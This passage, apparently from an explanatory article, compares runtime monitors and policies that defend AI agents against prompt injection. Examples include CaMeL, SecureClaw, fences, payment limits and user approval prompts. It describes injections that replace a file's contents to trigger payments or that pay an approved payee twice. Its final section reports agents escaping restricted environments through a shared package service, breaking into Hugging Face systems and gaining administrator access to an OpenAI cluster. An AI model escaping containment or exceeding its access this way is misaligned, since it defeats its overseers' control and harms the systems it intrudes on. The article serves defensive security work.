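| Ma and Schmid | GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% | 29.9% |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-max | 79.6% | 46.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.3% | 30.8% |

Some of the variation may come from how researchers connect a defence to a benchmark. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison because fitting it into the test system would have meant replacing its central mechanism. A developer choosing between these defences should run them with the same model, tools and attacks.

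### Writing down what the user wants

The tank's safe set is easy to define because the tank overflows at 1.5 metres. An agent's policy can be harder to define because it may have to express a rule such as "do not share sensitive data", and what counts as sensitive depends on the context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls translating such rules into precise policies an open research problem. A language model can translate them, as in a system called Progent, but nobody can prove that the resulting policy matches what the user meant, so the monitor might reliably enforce the wrong policy.

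Sometimes no policy can block an attack without also blocking the legitimate action. Garby and colleagues built an agent that follows labels more strictly than CaMeL does. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both with the same combination of task and attack. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Forbidding payments based on the file's contents would have stopped the attack but made the user's task impossible. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of the same kind.

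Designers can still set limits that apply whatever the user intended, such as a maximum payment. Like the tank's overflow level, a payment limit is easy to check, and it restricts the damage even when the model is completely wrong. But a payment can be below the limit and still be wrong.

### Stopping halfway

When a monitor takes control of the tank, it can run the pump at half power. It can refuse an agent's next tool call just as easily, but the result may not be a safe state. If the paper-ordering agent cancels an order with one supplier to buy from another, and the monitor then blocks the purchase, the office has no paper on the way.

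SecureClaw offers a partial fallback. After refusing an action, it can suggest a safer one, such as saving an email as a draft and asking for approval. In a sample of 50 tasks from another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, this raised the completion rate from 70 to 86 per cent, and no attack succeeded. Saving a draft is a good substitute for sending an email, but the fallback cannot reverse actions already taken, such as cancelling an order.

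Garby and colleagues' agent tests its program on simulated accounts before running it on real ones. This catches many programming errors that could otherwise stop the agent partway through and lead it to repeat a payment when it retried. But the test does not reveal violations of the data-flow rules, so the monitor could still block a step in the middle of the real run.

Language models that advise the operators of physical plants are closer to the original Simplex setting, because engineers can describe the plant's limits. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates such advice by checking whether the proposed action has good evidence, falls within the model's authority and has acceptable physical consequences. Failing any check rules the action out, however good the diagnosis. "Hold", "verify" and "escalate" also count as correct answers when the evidence is poor. For the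 tank, if the level reading seems unreliable, the model could recommend checking the sensor instead of changing the pump setting. Misra and colleagues say their framework does not inherit the guarantees of a verified Simplex system.

### Permitted actions that add up to harm

A monitor that checks each action separately can miss harm that builds up over several actions, even when no attacker is involved. Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, describe an agent that divides capacity in a mobile-phone network. It could repeatedly take a little capacity from the emergency services, passing the local check each time, until the network could no longer recover as fast as the rules require. A hospital agent could also speed up several discharges that each look justified but together break a rule on how long patients must stay under observation.

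The tank's barrier filter also checks one step at a time, which works because the current depth captures everything about the past that matters for overflow. An agent's monitor has no equivalent measurement, so it has to record the relevant history. For the paper-ordering agent, this could include how many boxes it has bought this month and which confidential files it has read.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) shows the difference with a list of approved payees. The list blocks every injection that tries to pay someone else, but it doesn't block an injection that pays an approved company twice. Preventing the second payment requires a record of the first. The paper also describes a simple rule with memory, which it calls a fence. Before an agent first reads untrusted content, the system takes away every tool an injection might misuse. With a session fence, the agent gets those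 tools back only in a new session. This rule is easy to enforce, but it would stop the paper-ordering agent from placing an order after checking the supplier's prices.

### Asking the user

When a policy doesn't determine whether an action is allowed, the software can ask the user to approve it. Willison warns that people who face constant requests may start agreeing to everything, a risk the CaMeL researchers also acknowledge. Lotfi and colleagues note that an agent may make thousands of tool calls while a person reviews only a handful. Willison is also uneasy about asking ordinary users to write security policies, since he finds it difficult himself after two decades of working with secure software.

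Even a careful user may not have enough information to decide whether to approve a request. If an attacker has replaced Bob's address with a similar one, and the software asks whether to send a document to that address, the request looks normal.

To ask users for approval less often, Tallam and Miller suggest allowing low-risk actions after a basic check, such as reading a calendar, asking for a quick confirmation when untrusted data affects changes to the user's own files, and requiring stronger approval for payments and outgoing emails. This is sensible, but they give no figures for how many requests it would avoid or whether users would read the remaining ones more carefully.

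Another approach is to make some decisions before the agent reads anything untrusted. Garby and colleagues let the planning model mark in advance which outside data the program may treat as trusted. With Qwen3.7-plus, their agent completed 36 of 48 runs with this option and 30 without it. However, the option slightly weakened security, because it made the two successful payment attacks possible.

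*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed sources could justify looser rules, for example when an agent follows instructions in a software company's official documentation. But a signature on text, like one on a sensor reading, shows only where it came from, so the text could still be incorrect or unsafe to follow.

### Agents that escape their restrictions

A more fundamental objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will bypass the monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI was training and testing agents with some of their safeguards turned off. The agents ran in separate, restricted environments but shared a service for downloading software packages. With no outside attacker directing them, they used this service to communicate with one another and reach the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company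 that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

The paper's reply is that the restrictions were incomplete. The agents could make the package service send requests on their behalf, so the network restrictions did not cover every route. This explains the incident, but it is weak evidence that a complete implementation is achievable, because any escape could be explained the same way. An operator can at least list every service the agent can reach, including shared ones, and check what each could do on the agent's behalf.
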